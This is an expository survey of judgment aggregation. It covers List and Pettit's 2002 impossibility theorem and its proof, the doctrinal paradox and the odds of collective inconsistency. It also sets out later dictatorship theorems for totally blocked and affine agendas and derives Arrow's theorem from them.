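# List and Pettit's impossibility theorem on judgment aggregation and its generalizations

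## The 2002 theorem and its proof

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can form yes/no judgments on several connected questions from the judgments of its members. Courts, hiring committees and expert panels often face this task, and they usually handle it by voting. Majority voting has a few attractive features, such as counting everyone equally. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no procedure with those features, including majority voting itself, can guarantee the group a consistent set of answers, even if every member's own answers are consistent. The theorem started a field that now spans economics, philosophy, law and computer science.

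The problem first drew attention in law. In an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, three judges hear a breach-of-contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
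| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge applies the law correctly. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the two premises and then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses, because two judges accept the contract and two accept the breach, though only judge 1 accepts both. Kornhauser and Sager called this clash between two ways of counting votes the doctrinal paradox. They thought neither way was always better, and suggested that a court in this position discuss such matters as whether the outcome or the rationale is more important, then hold a "metavote" on which way to use. Poisson had described something similar in 1837, as had the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

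Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the case to any group that bases its judgments on reasons. He renamed it the discursive dilemma because it does not depend on legal doctrine and is a hard choice rather than a paradox in the strict sense. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, points out that the emphasis also moved from the conflict between two voting methods to the contradiction within the whole set of propositions the group accepts.

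List and Pettit's own workplace example is starker than the court example. The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two votes to one. Voting on the premises therefore commits the group to giving up the pay rise, even though all three workers oppose doing so.

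A judgment, in this literature, is a yes or no answer. Being 70 percent confident that a contract was valid is a degree of belief rather than a judgment, and List and Pettit treat the pooling of such degrees as a separate problem. Judgments also differ from preferences. According to Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* (2004), a person has the final say over what she prefers, but her judgments can be wrong by an outside standard. Three friends choosing a restaurant can count votes and ignore the reasons behind them. A court that did the same with its verdicts would have trouble writing an opinion, because an opinion has to explain the verdict.

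### The model

The *agenda* is the set of propositions to be judged, together with their negations. Let P be "the contract was valid" and Q be "the defendant breached it". Given the law, "the defendant is liable" amounts to "P and Q". The court's agenda has six members: P, Q, "P and Q", and the negation of each. The negation of "P and Q" is important below, and we will call it "not both".

A *judgment set* contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or the group accepts. It is complete if it includes one side of every issue, and consistent if everything in it could be true together. The three yes/no questions here have eight possible combinations of answers, but only four are consistent, because the answers on P and Q settle the answer on "P and Q".

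A *profile* is a list of judgment sets, one for each person. With three judges and four possible judgment sets each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles, and the table above shows one of them. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one judgment set for the group. Majority voting on each proposition separately is an aggregation rule, and so is always adopting judge 2's judgment set.

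### The four conditions

*Universal domain* requires the rule to accept every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets. List and Pettit argue that a procedure is hardly satisfactory if it works only when people happen to hold convenient opinions. They call the condition "scarcely contestable", but add "or so it would seem". Real people are often inconsistent or undecided, but a rule that fails on complete and consistent judgment sets would still fail on them if it accepted other judgment sets too.

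*Collective rationality* requires the group's judgment set to be complete and consistent. The set must therefore contain every proposition on the agenda that it entails, so a group that accepts P and accepts Q must also accept "P and Q". List and Pettit split this requirement into completeness, deductive closure (accepting what one's judgments entail), and a thin form of consistency that only rules out accepting both a proposition and its negation. Thin consistency and closure together give ordinary logical consistency. They argue that a group has to act on its judgments and answer for them to its members and to outsiders. A political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending can't ignore those votes when it considers other spending cuts in September.

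Kornhauser and Sager question this condition in their 2004 article. They argue that for many group decisions, such as choosing a restaurant, it is implausible to ask for coherence at the level of reasons at all. This is a fair point about preferences, but it is less persuasive for a court or a safety committee, where people expect the reasons to support the decision.

*Anonymity* means that the result doesn't change when people swap judgment sets, so it can depend on how many people support a proposition but not on who they are.

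The proof relies most heavily on the remaining condition, *systematicity*, which is also the most open to question. If exactly the same people accept one proposition as accept another, the group must treat the two propositions alike, and its judgment must depend on the individual judgments in the same way in every profile. In effect, the group must use a single lookup table for every proposition on the agenda. The table takes a row of individual yeses and noes and returns one yes or no for the group.

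In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) separates systematicity into two requirements. Independence says that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what individuals think of that proposition. Neutrality says that it depends on their judgments in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit defend the two together as even-handedness between issues. They argue that if majorities rule in one case they ought to rule in the next, and that no proposition should get special weight in deciding the others.

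List and Pettit also concede, in a footnote, that systematicity is "undeniably a demanding condition". The agenda includes negations, so the group must apply the same standard to "liable" and "not liable". Suppose a court finds a defendant liable only if two thirds of the judges say so, and otherwise finds for the defendant. Many people would consider this a sensible way to protect defendants, but it violates systematicity because "not liable" needs fewer votes than "liable". The premise-by-premise procedure also violates it, since the court then settles liability by the votes on other questions. Mongin writes that the condition "has little to say for itself" beyond the fact that many voting rules satisfy it. List and Pettit wonder whether the impossibility would survive if the rule could treat propositions of different logical form differently, but they leave the question for later research.

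### The proof

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda contains at least two distinct atomic propositions P and Q (propositions not built out of simpler ones), their conjunction "P and Q", and the negation of that conjunction. No aggregation rule for such a group satisfies universal domain, anonymity, systematicity and collective rationality together.

The proof, by List, is short. Suppose a rule satisfies all four conditions. By systematicity, the lookup table determines the group's answer on every proposition. Suppose persons 1 and 2 accept P and person 3 rejects it, and let persons 1 and 3 trade judgment sets, so that the supporters of P are now persons 2 and 3. By anonymity the group's answer stays the same, so the table must give the same output for yes-yes-no and no-yes-yes. Such trades can turn any row of yeses and noes into any other row with the same number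 of yeses, and universal domain ensures that every row can occur. The table therefore depends only on how many people say yes. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both, even if the supporters are different people.

All that remains is to find a profile where equal numbers lead to trouble. List and Pettit give one that works for any size of group. Here it is for the first five people:

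| | P | Q | P and Q | Not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| *Supporters among three* | *2* | *2* | *1* | *2* |
| Person 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Person 5 | no | no | no | yes |
| *Supporters among five* | *3* | *3* | *2* | *3* |

The first three rows repeat the judgments from the court example. Everyone after person 5 copies person 4 if their number is even and person 5 if it is odd.

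Suppose the group has an even number of members. With two people, one accepts "P and Q" and the other accepts "not both". With four, persons 1 and 4 are on one side and persons 2 and 3 are on the other. Each further pair adds one supporter to each side, so "P and Q" and its negation always have equal support. Propositions with equal support must be treated the same way, so the group accepts both or neither. Accepting both is a contradiction, and accepting neither leaves the group's judgment set incomplete.

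This half of the proof is, in a sense, a trick with ties. It would work with a single proposition and no conjunction, since a group split evenly over P must accept both P and "not P" or neither if it has to treat them alike. List and Pettit anticipated this objection and answered that the impossibility also holds for groups with an odd number of members, where no such tie can arise.

In a group with an odd number n of people, three or more, P, Q and "not both" can each have (n + 1)/2 supporters. Among three people, each proposition has two supporters. Among five, each has three: persons 1, 2 and 4 accept P, persons 1, 3 and 4 accept Q, and persons 2, 3 and 5 accept "not both". Each new pair adds one supporter to each proposition, because the even-numbered person supports P and Q and the odd-numbered person supports "not both".

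The three propositions again have equal support, so the group must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it holds that P is true, that Q is true, and that they are not both true, which is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q". These are also contradictory, since "P and Q" entails P, and this completes the proof.

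The argument covers every rule that depends only on the number of supporters, not just majority voting. With three people that number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a rule must assign yes or no to each. That makes sixteen possible rules, and all of them fail on the court's profile. Majority voting accepts anything with at least two supporters, so it accepts P, Q and "not both", which are inconsistent. Unanimity accepts nothing with only one or two supporters, so here it accepts nothing and is incomplete. A rule that sides with the minority accepts "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which are also inconsistent. Raising or lowering the threshold, the natural first repair, can therefore only change the kind of failure.

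The odd case uses three propositions, any two of which can be true together but not all three. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each accept a different two of them. Other connectives also produce such triples, and List's review restates the theorem for agendas with "P or Q" or "if P then Q" in place of "P and Q". Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give a conditional example with three climate experts. P is that greenhouse gas concentration in 2050 will exceed a certain level, Q is that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free, and the agenda also includes "if P then Q". One expert accepts all three. Another accepts P but rejects the conditional and Q, and the last accepts the conditional but rejects P and Q. Majorities therefore accept P and "if P then Q" but reject Q. The experts disagree about how the facts are connected as well as about the facts themselves, and the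 example doesn't depend on a body of law or an agreed division into premises and conclusion.

### What the theorem leaves open

A critic can fairly say that an assumption as strong as systematicity was bound to produce an impossibility. The 2002 result doesn't show whether independence alone would be enough for one, or which agendas besides these simple ones are affected. Mongin writes that stronger theorems soon superseded it. Those theorems address both questions, as well as the connection with Arrow's theorem on preferences. List and Pettit also described several ways for groups to respond to the result by giving up one of its conditions.

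The theorem also doesn't establish how often a group will contradict itself. The proof needs only one bad profile for each group size, and bad profiles might be rare. Under majority voting in the three-judge court, the group's judgments are inconsistent only if one judge accepts both premises, one accepts only the contract and one accepts only the breach. There are six ways to assign these roles, so 6 of the 64 profiles are bad. If all profiles are equally likely, the chance of inconsistency is about 9 percent.

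List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated the chance of inconsistency in larger groups. If the four judgment sets stay equally likely and people judge independently, the chance rises to about 22 percent with 11 people and approaches 25 percent as the group grows. In a large group, each premise wins a majority about half the time, so both do about a quarter of the time. But only around a quarter of the members accept the conjunction, so the majority rejects it.

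But small departures from equal likelihood greatly change the chance of inconsistency. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of accepting both premises, a 25 percent chance of accepting only P, the same for only Q, and a 20 percent chance of accepting neither. The chance of inconsistency is then 11 percent for three people, 71 percent for 101 and nearly 100 percent for 1,001. Inconsistency becomes almost certain as the group grows if each person is more likely than not to accept each premise but less likely than not to accept both. If the chance of accepting both is above one half, or the chance of accepting P, or of accepting Q, is below one half, the chance of inconsistency approaches zero.

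List shows that majority voting can lead a group to inconsistent judgments even when its members are moderately good at finding the truth. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each person independently gets each one right with the same probability. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time on each premise is right on both only about 42 percent of the time. A large group of such people will almost surely accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q". If individual accuracy exceeds the square root of one half, roughly 71 percent, a large group will almost surely accept all three.

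These figures assume that people's judgments are independent draws from a single distribution, which poorly describes judges who have sat through the same trial and argued about it afterwards. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let people's underlying views be correlated in any way and assume only that the random noise around those views is independent. They also allow any number of premises and voting thresholds other than one half. They ask how likely inconsistency is when an adversary picks the underlying views, from a permitted range, to maximize that probability. Under mild conditions, as the group grows, this worst-case probability either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or does not shrink toward zero. Which case applies depends on the permitted views, the thresholds and the logical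 connection between premises and conclusion.

List thought the paradox likely to occur under plausible conditions, and his numbers show that it needn't be rare. It is much harder to say whether real groups meet those conditions. Liu and Xia note that datasets are scarce because many classic applications are in places like courts, where decisions are infrequent and high-stakes, and individual judgments are often private.

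## Which sets of questions force a dictatorship

List and Pettit's proof depends on systematicity, which requires the group to use the same lookup table for every proposition. Later authors kept only independence, the less demanding half of that condition, which lets a court use one table for "the contract was valid" and another for "the defendant is liable". They also replaced anonymity with the much weaker requirement that the rule not be a dictatorship, and added the unanimity principle, under which the group accepts whatever everyone accepts. A dictatorship meets all the other conditions because it copies one person's consistent judgments. The new question was which agendas allow no other rule to meet them.

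List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, record the common objection that independence ignores the logical connections that create the problem. The best defence of independence is that it helps prevent strategic voting. Suppose the court votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them. Judge 2 thinks that the contract was valid but that there was no breach, and the court is about to find the defendant liable. If she also votes, against her own view, that the contract was invalid, she gets the verdict she believes is correct. According to List and Puppe, a rule with universal domain excludes all such opportunities if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

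### Minimal inconsistent sets, total blockedness and parity

A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. In the court's agenda, "P", "Q" and "not (P and Q)" form such a set. The propositions "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q" are inconsistent but not minimally so, because "not P" already contradicts "P and Q".

Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, show that majority voting among an odd number of people is always consistent if and only if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. Any two majorities share at least one person, and a consistent person can't accept two contradictory propositions. But three majorities may have no member in common, as happens in the court. Majority voting is always consistent on an agenda that asks whether the sea will rise by more than 30 centimetres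 and whether it will rise by more than 60, because the only inconsistent combination of answers is yes to 60 and no to 30.

One proposition *conditionally entails* another if the first, together with the negation of the second, belongs to a minimal inconsistent set. Anyone who accepts the first proposition and the members of that set other than these two must accept the second. For example, P entails "P and Q" given Q, and it entails "not Q" given "not both P and Q". An agenda is *totally blocked* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other, including from each proposition to its own negation.

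An agenda is *affine* if its only logical constraints concern whether the number of yeses to certain questions is odd or even. For example, answers to P, Q and "P if and only if Q" are consistent exactly when the number of yeses is odd (one or three). Affine agendas are rare. *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman 2010) shows that they are the agendas one can write using only "not" and "if and only if" to connect simple propositions.

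### The theorems

Nehring and Puppe gave the first full answer in a 2002 manuscript that they drew on for the 2010 article. They assume a finite agenda, a group of two or more people, and a rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence, the unanimity principle and monotonicity. Dictatorships are the only such rules if and only if the agenda is totally blocked.

They call monotonicity "extremely compelling" for rules that already satisfy independence, and it is hard to disagree. But Arrow's theorem doesn't assume monotonicity, so an exact counterpart can't assume it either. Dokow and Holzman proved that without monotonicity, the other conditions leave only dictatorships if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and not affine. They also assume that the agenda is finite and that every proposition on it can be true and can be false. If an agenda is affine or not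 totally blocked, some non-dictatorial rule exists for every group of three or more. With two people, only total blockedness matters, because the unanimity principle already makes every independent rule monotonic. If one of the two accepts a proposition, adding support makes acceptance unanimous, so the group must accept it too.

Dietrich and List independently proved the "if" half of this result as Theorem 2 of *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (2005, published in a journal in 2007). Their theorem covers many kinds of logic and also infinite agendas, for which they use path-connectedness, a condition slightly weaker than total blockedness.

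Their Theorem 1 extends the 2002 result by dropping anonymity while keeping universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity. If the agenda is not affine and has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships and inverse dictatorships, in which the group always accepts the opposite of what one person accepts. Inverse dictatorships seldom guarantee consistent judgments. For example, if the person accepts P and rejects both Q and "P and Q", the group has to contradict itself by rejecting P while accepting Q and "P and Q". So on List and Pettit's original agenda, only dictatorships meet the conditions.

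### Why a dictator emerges

The proof uses *winning coalitions*. A coalition wins for a proposition if the group accepts that proposition whenever the coalition's members accept it and everyone else rejects it. Independence ensures that whether a coalition wins doesn't depend on anyone's judgments about other propositions. The argument below follows Dokow and Holzman's, using P, Q and "not both" as the minimal inconsistent set. It assumes that these propositions belong to a totally blocked agenda, like the last of the three compared below.

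The first step shows that if a coalition wins for one proposition, it also wins for any proposition that the first conditionally entails. Suppose a coalition wins for P, its members accept P, Q and "P and Q", and everyone else accepts Q but rejects P and "P and Q". The group accepts P because the coalition wins for it, and Q because everyone accepts it. It must then accept "P and Q", which only the coalition's members accept, so the coalition wins for "P and Q" too. The same construction works for any conditional entailment. In a totally blocked agenda, chains of conditional entailments connect every proposition to every other, so all propositions have the same winning coalitions. Systematicity therefore follows from the agenda's structure and need not be assumed. Since the group accepts exactly one side of each issue, a coalition wins exactly when the people outside it do not.

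The next step is to show that when a winning coalition is split in two, one of the parts also wins. Suppose both parts lose. Let one part accept only P, let the other accept only Q, and let everyone outside the coalition accept P, Q and "P and Q". This is the court's profile with groups of people in place of the judges. Only a losing part rejects P, so the group accepts P, and it accepts Q for the same reason. But the whole coalition accepts "not both", and it wins, so the group accepts that too, which is a contradiction. The group as a whole wins by unanimity, so splitting it repeatedly and keeping the winning part each time leaves a single person who wins alone.

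That person is not yet a dictator, because she wins alone but might lose when others join her. Monotonicity rules this out, which completes the proof of Nehring and Puppe's theorem. Without monotonicity, suppose that a coalition wins but a larger one containing it loses. Let the smaller coalition accept only P, the people who joined it accept neither P nor Q, and everyone else accept only Q. The group accepts P because the smaller coalition wins, and it accepts Q because everyone outside the larger, losing coalition accepts Q. But everyone accepts "not both", so the group does too, which is another contradiction. Adding members to a winning coalition therefore never makes it lose, so every coalition containing this person wins, every coalition without her loses, and the group always agrees with her.

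This last step needs some people to reject both P and Q while still accepting "not both", so the minimal inconsistent set must become consistent when two of its members are negated. Dokow and Holzman prove that every agenda has such a set unless the agenda is affine.

The proof also shows why Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 does not require total blockedness. The theorem assumes systematicity, so chains of entailments are not needed to show that a coalition that wins on one proposition also wins on the others.

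### Three agendas compared

Small changes to the questions make a large difference. This table gives the rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and the unanimity principle:

| Agenda (with negations) | Totally blocked? | Affine? | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, "P and Q" | no | no | every yes needs all members of a fixed subgroup |
| P, Q, "P if and only if Q" | yes | yes | parity within a fixed subgroup of odd size |
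| P, Q, "P and Q", "P or Q" | yes | no | dictatorships |

The court's agenda of P, Q and "P and Q" is not totally blocked. Accepting one proposition can lead to rejecting another, as when accepting P means rejecting Q because "P and Q" has been rejected. But no chain of such entailments leads from a rejection back to an acceptance.

Nehring and Puppe use quotas to find the rules that treat everyone equally. A proposition's quota is the number of supporters it needs for the group to accept it, and every anonymous, independent and monotonic rule amounts to a list of quotas. In a group of n people, the quotas for a proposition and its negation must sum to n + 1, so that the group accepts exactly one of them. The difference between n and a proposition's quota is the largest number of people who can reject the proposition without stopping the group from accepting it. In each minimal inconsistent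 set, these differences must sum to less than n. Otherwise each person could reject one proposition in the set and the group would still accept them all.

Let a, b and c be the quotas for P, Q and "P and Q". The quota for "not P" is then n + 1 − a, and the quota for "not both" is n + 1 − c. The three minimal inconsistent sets that contain more than a proposition and its own negation give:

- "not P" and "P and Q": (a − 1) + (n − c) < n, so a ≤ c.
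- "not Q" and "P and Q": (b − 1) + (n − c) < n, so b ≤ c.
- P, Q and "not both": (n − a) + (n − b) + (c − 1) < n, so a + b ≥ n + c.

Since a is at most c, the last line requires b to be at least n. No quota can exceed n, so b = n. The same reasoning gives a = n, and since c is at least a, c = n as well. The group therefore answers yes to a question only if every member does, and otherwise answers no.

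This rule is consistent but works badly for a court. In the three-judge case, the court would find no valid contract and no breach, although two of the three judges accept each. According to Dokow and Holzman, dropping anonymity and monotonicity adds only rules that give this veto to a fixed subgroup and ignore everyone else.

**P, Q, "P if and only if Q".** This agenda is totally blocked, so every monotonic rule is a dictatorship. But because it is affine, a group with an odd number of members can use a parity rule, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of people accept it:

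| | P | Q | P if and only if Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person 3 | no | no | yes |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* |
| *Parity rule* | *no* | *yes* | *no* |

Majority voting gives inconsistent answers here, but the parity rule, which answers yes to a question when an odd number of people do, gives consistent ones. Each person says yes to an odd number of questions, and the number of people is odd, so the total number of yeses is odd. An odd number of questions must therefore have an odd number of yeses. The group then also says yes to an odd number of questions, which is all that consistency requires.

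The result is still absurd, because the group rejects P, which two of the three accept, and accepts Q, which only one accepts. If person 2 adopted person 3's judgments, P would lose a supporter, but the group would then accept it. Dokow and Holzman call this escape from dictatorship "narrow and unattractive" and prove that parity rules are the only escape for totally blocked affine agendas.

It also depends on a technical reading of "if and only if" that makes the statement true whenever P and Q are both false. In everyday speech, someone can reject P, reject Q and deny that either depends on the other. Dietrich and List (2005), in *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, point out that the agenda is no longer affine on this arguably more realistic reading.

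Adding "P or Q" to the court's agenda of P, Q and "P and Q" defeats the unanimity rule, even though anyone who has judged both P and Q has already settled whether "P or Q" is true. In the court's profile, all three judges accept "P or Q", so the group must accept it. But the group also rejects both P and Q, because neither has unanimous support, and so its judgments are inconsistent.

The new question supplies the missing route from a no back to a yes. Writing "neither" for the negation of "P or Q", a single loop visits all eight propositions:

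| Accepting | entails | given |
|---|---|---|
| P | P and Q | Q |
| P and Q | P or Q | nothing else |
| P or Q | Q | not P |
| Q | not P | not both |
| not P | neither | not Q |
| neither | not both | nothing else |
| not both | not Q | P |
| not Q | P | P or Q |

The agenda is therefore totally blocked. It also isn't affine, so only dictatorships remain. To see why it isn't affine, suppose one person accepts only P and "P or Q", another accepts only Q and "P or Q", and a third rejects all four propositions. Under the parity rule, the group would accept both P and Q but reject "P and Q" and "P or Q", which is inconsistent.

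Some ordinary decisions have the same structure. Suppose a committee must hire at least one of three applicants but can't hire all three. Nehring and Puppe show that this agenda is totally blocked. It also isn't affine, because it allows six consistent judgment sets and an affine agenda always allows a power of two. It therefore forces a dictatorship. If the committee may hire all three but still has to hire at least one, the only minimal inconsistent set apart from the trivial pairs is the rejection of all three applicants. The quota condition then permits a rule under which the committee rejects an applicant only if more than two thirds of its members vote to do so.

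Dokow and Holzman observe that the Arrow-style result does not apply to the usual presentations of the doctrinal paradox, which have two free premises and a conclusion that depends on them. They suggest this may be why List and Pettit used stronger conditions in 2002. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List note that Arrow's theorem applies whenever majority voting can produce inconsistent preferences. By contrast, some agendas on which majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments still permit other independent rules, though these may be as unappealing as giving every judge a veto.

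### Changing the other conditions

The unanimity rule works in the court because it favours "no", which would be arbitrary in many other settings. Dietrich and List therefore consider *unbiasedness*, which requires a rule to treat each proposition and its negation alike but lets it treat different issues differently. They show that only dictatorships satisfy both unbiasedness and the unanimity principle if the agenda is not affine, has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions, and doesn't split into two logically unrelated parts. The court's agenda meets all three conditions.

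Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, apply a similar condition to questions about what must be true. In one of their models, adding another "it must be that" to a claim moves it one place around a ring of possible situations. A small case resembles four wells in a circle, where each question asks whether two neighbouring wells are both safe. Anyone who says that wells 1 and 2 are safe, and that wells 3 and 4 are safe, must also say that wells 2 and 3 are safe. These links force a dictatorship under unbiasedness and unanimity, even though every question concerns the same simple claim.

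In 2026 Dietrich and List proved an impossibility theorem that also covers affine agendas. It applies whenever some minimal inconsistent set has more than two members. Besides universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, the theorem assumes that the group's judgment set stays the same when another person adopts it. It also assumes neutrality when the group splits into two camps, each with its own judgment set. If one camp's set becomes the group's, that camp must also prevail when the two camps swap sets. The unanimity rule violates this condition because a lone judge who rejects everything prevails over colleagues who accept everything, but loses when they swap.

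Dropping the unanimity principle allows more rules, though not better ones. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus 2025) lists them for many agendas. The committee that must hire one or two of three applicants could use an inverse dictatorship. It could also hire one particular applicant and reject another whatever its members think, then decide on the third in any way it likes. Filmus also shows that if an agenda allows only dictator-like rules and fixed answers of this sort for groups of two, the same is true for groups of every size. A computer proof checker has verified the main results.

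*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) shows that an independent rule that is only very rarely inconsistent can't be very different from one that is always consistent. The result assumes that people draw their judgment sets independently from a single distribution in which every consistent set has some chance of occurring. If an independent rule is consistent with high enough probability, then some always-consistent independent rule gives the same answer on each proposition in nearly all cases. The probability required depends on the agenda and the distribution, but not on the size of the group.

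This fits List's finding that majority voting in a large court is almost always consistent if each judge is more likely than not to accept both premises. The majority then nearly always says yes to everything, so majority voting is close to a rule that ignores the judges and always answers yes. For most agendas, however, the proof works only if the probability of inconsistency is extremely small. The theorem is therefore of little use for assessing a rule that gives inconsistent answers once in a hundred cases, which many groups might be happy to use.

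## Arrow's theorem as a special case, and extensions beyond yes/no questions

The conditions in these dictatorship theorems come from an older result about rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied how a group can combine its members' rankings of three or more options, such as election candidates, into one ranking for the group. In the version for strict rankings, neither the members nor the group may rank two options as equal. Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorships if there are at least two people and the method meets three conditions:

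- *Universal domain*: it accepts every combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets all three conditions and isn't a dictatorship, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the problem in the eighteenth century:

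| | A above B? | B above C? | C above A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (A, B, C) | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 (B, C, A) | no | yes | yes |
| Person 3 (C, A, B) | yes | no | yes |
| *Majority* | *yes* | *yes* | *yes* |

Each person has a sensible ranking, but the majority puts A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Rankings as judgments

The table represents rankings as judgment sets. Each pair of options is an issue, and since there are no ties, the negation of "A is above B" is "B is above A". Consistency requires transitivity, so anyone who puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives becomes independence, and the Pareto principle becomes the unanimity principle. Dietrich and List used this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for strict rankings from their own theorem.

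With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of answers match a ranking. The other two, all yes and all no, are cycles. In Condorcet's paradox, the majority's answers form one of these cycles. A committee that must hire one or two of three applicants faces the same constraint, because it can't say yes to everyone or no to everyone.

A single loop of conditional entailments visits all six propositions:

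| Accepting | entails | given |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | C above B | C above A |
| C above B | C above A | B above A |
| C above A | B above A | B above C |
| B above A | B above C | A above C |
| B above C | A above C | A above B |
| A above C | A above B | C above B |

The agenda is therefore totally blocked. It is also not affine, because the number of rankings, six, is not a power of two, so only dictatorships remain. Dokow and Holzman extend the argument to any larger number of options. Every three options have a loop like this one, and loops that share a pair of options connect. The number of rankings of k options is k!, which is divisible by three, so it is never a power of two.

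Rankings are harder to aggregate than the court's agenda because a "no" about one pair is also a claim about which option is better. Transitivity therefore links noes to yeses as well as yeses to one another. A contrasting example, which Dokow and Holzman take from earlier work by Rubinstein and Fishburn, is a panel of botanists who must sort plants into families. If plants 1 and 2 belong together, and so do plants 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 must belong together. But judging that two plants are not in the same family does not place either in a particular family. The panel's judgments will therefore be consistent if it groups two plants together only when every botanist does. The same rule would work for rankings if people and the group could leave some pairs unranked.

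Condorcet treated a ranking as a set of yes/no answers, and Guilbaud took up the idea in the twentieth century. In 1975 Wilson proposed a general framework of linked yes/no issues to show that Arrow's theorem extends beyond preferences. Rubinstein and Fishburn then studied that framework algebraically. A theorem about judgments with exactly Arrow's conditions came later.

List and Pettit came close to Arrow's theorem in a 2004 article that compared it with their own. They proved that no rule for strict rankings satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity. For three people, Condorcet's table shows this. Each of the three claims has two supporters, so the group must accept all of them or none, and both produce a cycle. This result doesn't need the Pareto principle, but in other ways it assumes more than Arrow did. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't cover a group whose chair has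 extra votes, or one that requires a two-thirds majority to rank a reform above the status quo.

Nehring (2002), in *Arrow's Theorem as a Corollary*, derived Arrow's theorem from the characterization he had proved with Puppe. His proof did not need anonymity or systematicity, but it still assumed monotonicity, which later theorems by Dietrich and List and by Dokow and Holzman did not require. Nehring remarked that the ordering of the options plays a "purely combinatorial role" in his proof, meaning that it matters only because it makes some combinations of answers impossible.

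### Limits of the translation

Arrow's original theorem also allows people to rank options as equal. One way to represent this is to ask separately whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A, so that an indifferent person says yes to both. Dietrich and List point out that independence and the unanimity principle then demand more than Arrow's conditions. For example, the group's answer to one of these questions can't depend on people's answers to the other, whereas Arrow's conditions allow it to depend on both. Their theorem therefore yields only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's when ties are allowed. Dokow and Holzman later recovered the full version by allowing people to abstain on some issues.

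The translation covers only how people rank the options, so it leaves out methods that use numerical measures of welfare, such as adding up how much each person would gain. A philosophical objection is that a preference is a kind of desire, while accepting "A is better than B" is a belief. Dietrich and List reply that the propositions could be about what the group prefers, with each person's judgment set containing the ones she wants to be true. The mathematics is the same under either reading.

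It is much less clear how to treat judgments as preferences than how to treat preferences as judgments. Single propositions can't serve as the options, because several can be true together. We could use whole judgment sets instead, but then each judge would have to rank all of them, and her judgments identify only her favourite.

The judges' favourite judgment sets do not determine which set a majority prefers. List and Pettit describe three judges whose favourites are those of the original court case, so majority voting on the issues is inconsistent. Yet the judges can rank the sets so that a majority prefers "breach but no valid contract" to each of the other three. In another example, majority preferences between judgment sets form a cycle, but majority voting on the issues is consistent. Dietrich and List suspected that a useful translation in this direction would be hard to find, but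 did not prove that none exists.

### Dropping unanimity, and choosing without ranking

Arrow's theorem depends on the Pareto principle, and Mossel worked out which independent rules become possible without it. For three options, they match those open to the hiring committee: reversing one person's ranking, or fixing one option at the top or bottom and deciding between the other two in any way. With four or more options, mixtures are also possible, such as always ranking D last and letting one person order the rest.

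Filmus extended Mossel's theorem to many other agendas. One of his theorems covers agendas on which only the number of yeses determines whether answers are consistent. Every independent rule on such an agenda copies one person, reverses one person or fixes enough answers in advance to guarantee consistency, with a few exceptions. The exceptions are agendas that require:

- an even number of yeses, or an odd number
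- at least some minimum number of yeses, with or without the option of none
- at most some maximum number of yeses, with or without the option of all

Suppose a committee must fund exactly two of five applicants and votes on each applicant separately. The impossibility result applies to this agenda, so the committee must either copy one member or always fund the same two applicants. It can't reverse one member's answers, because that would fund three applicants.

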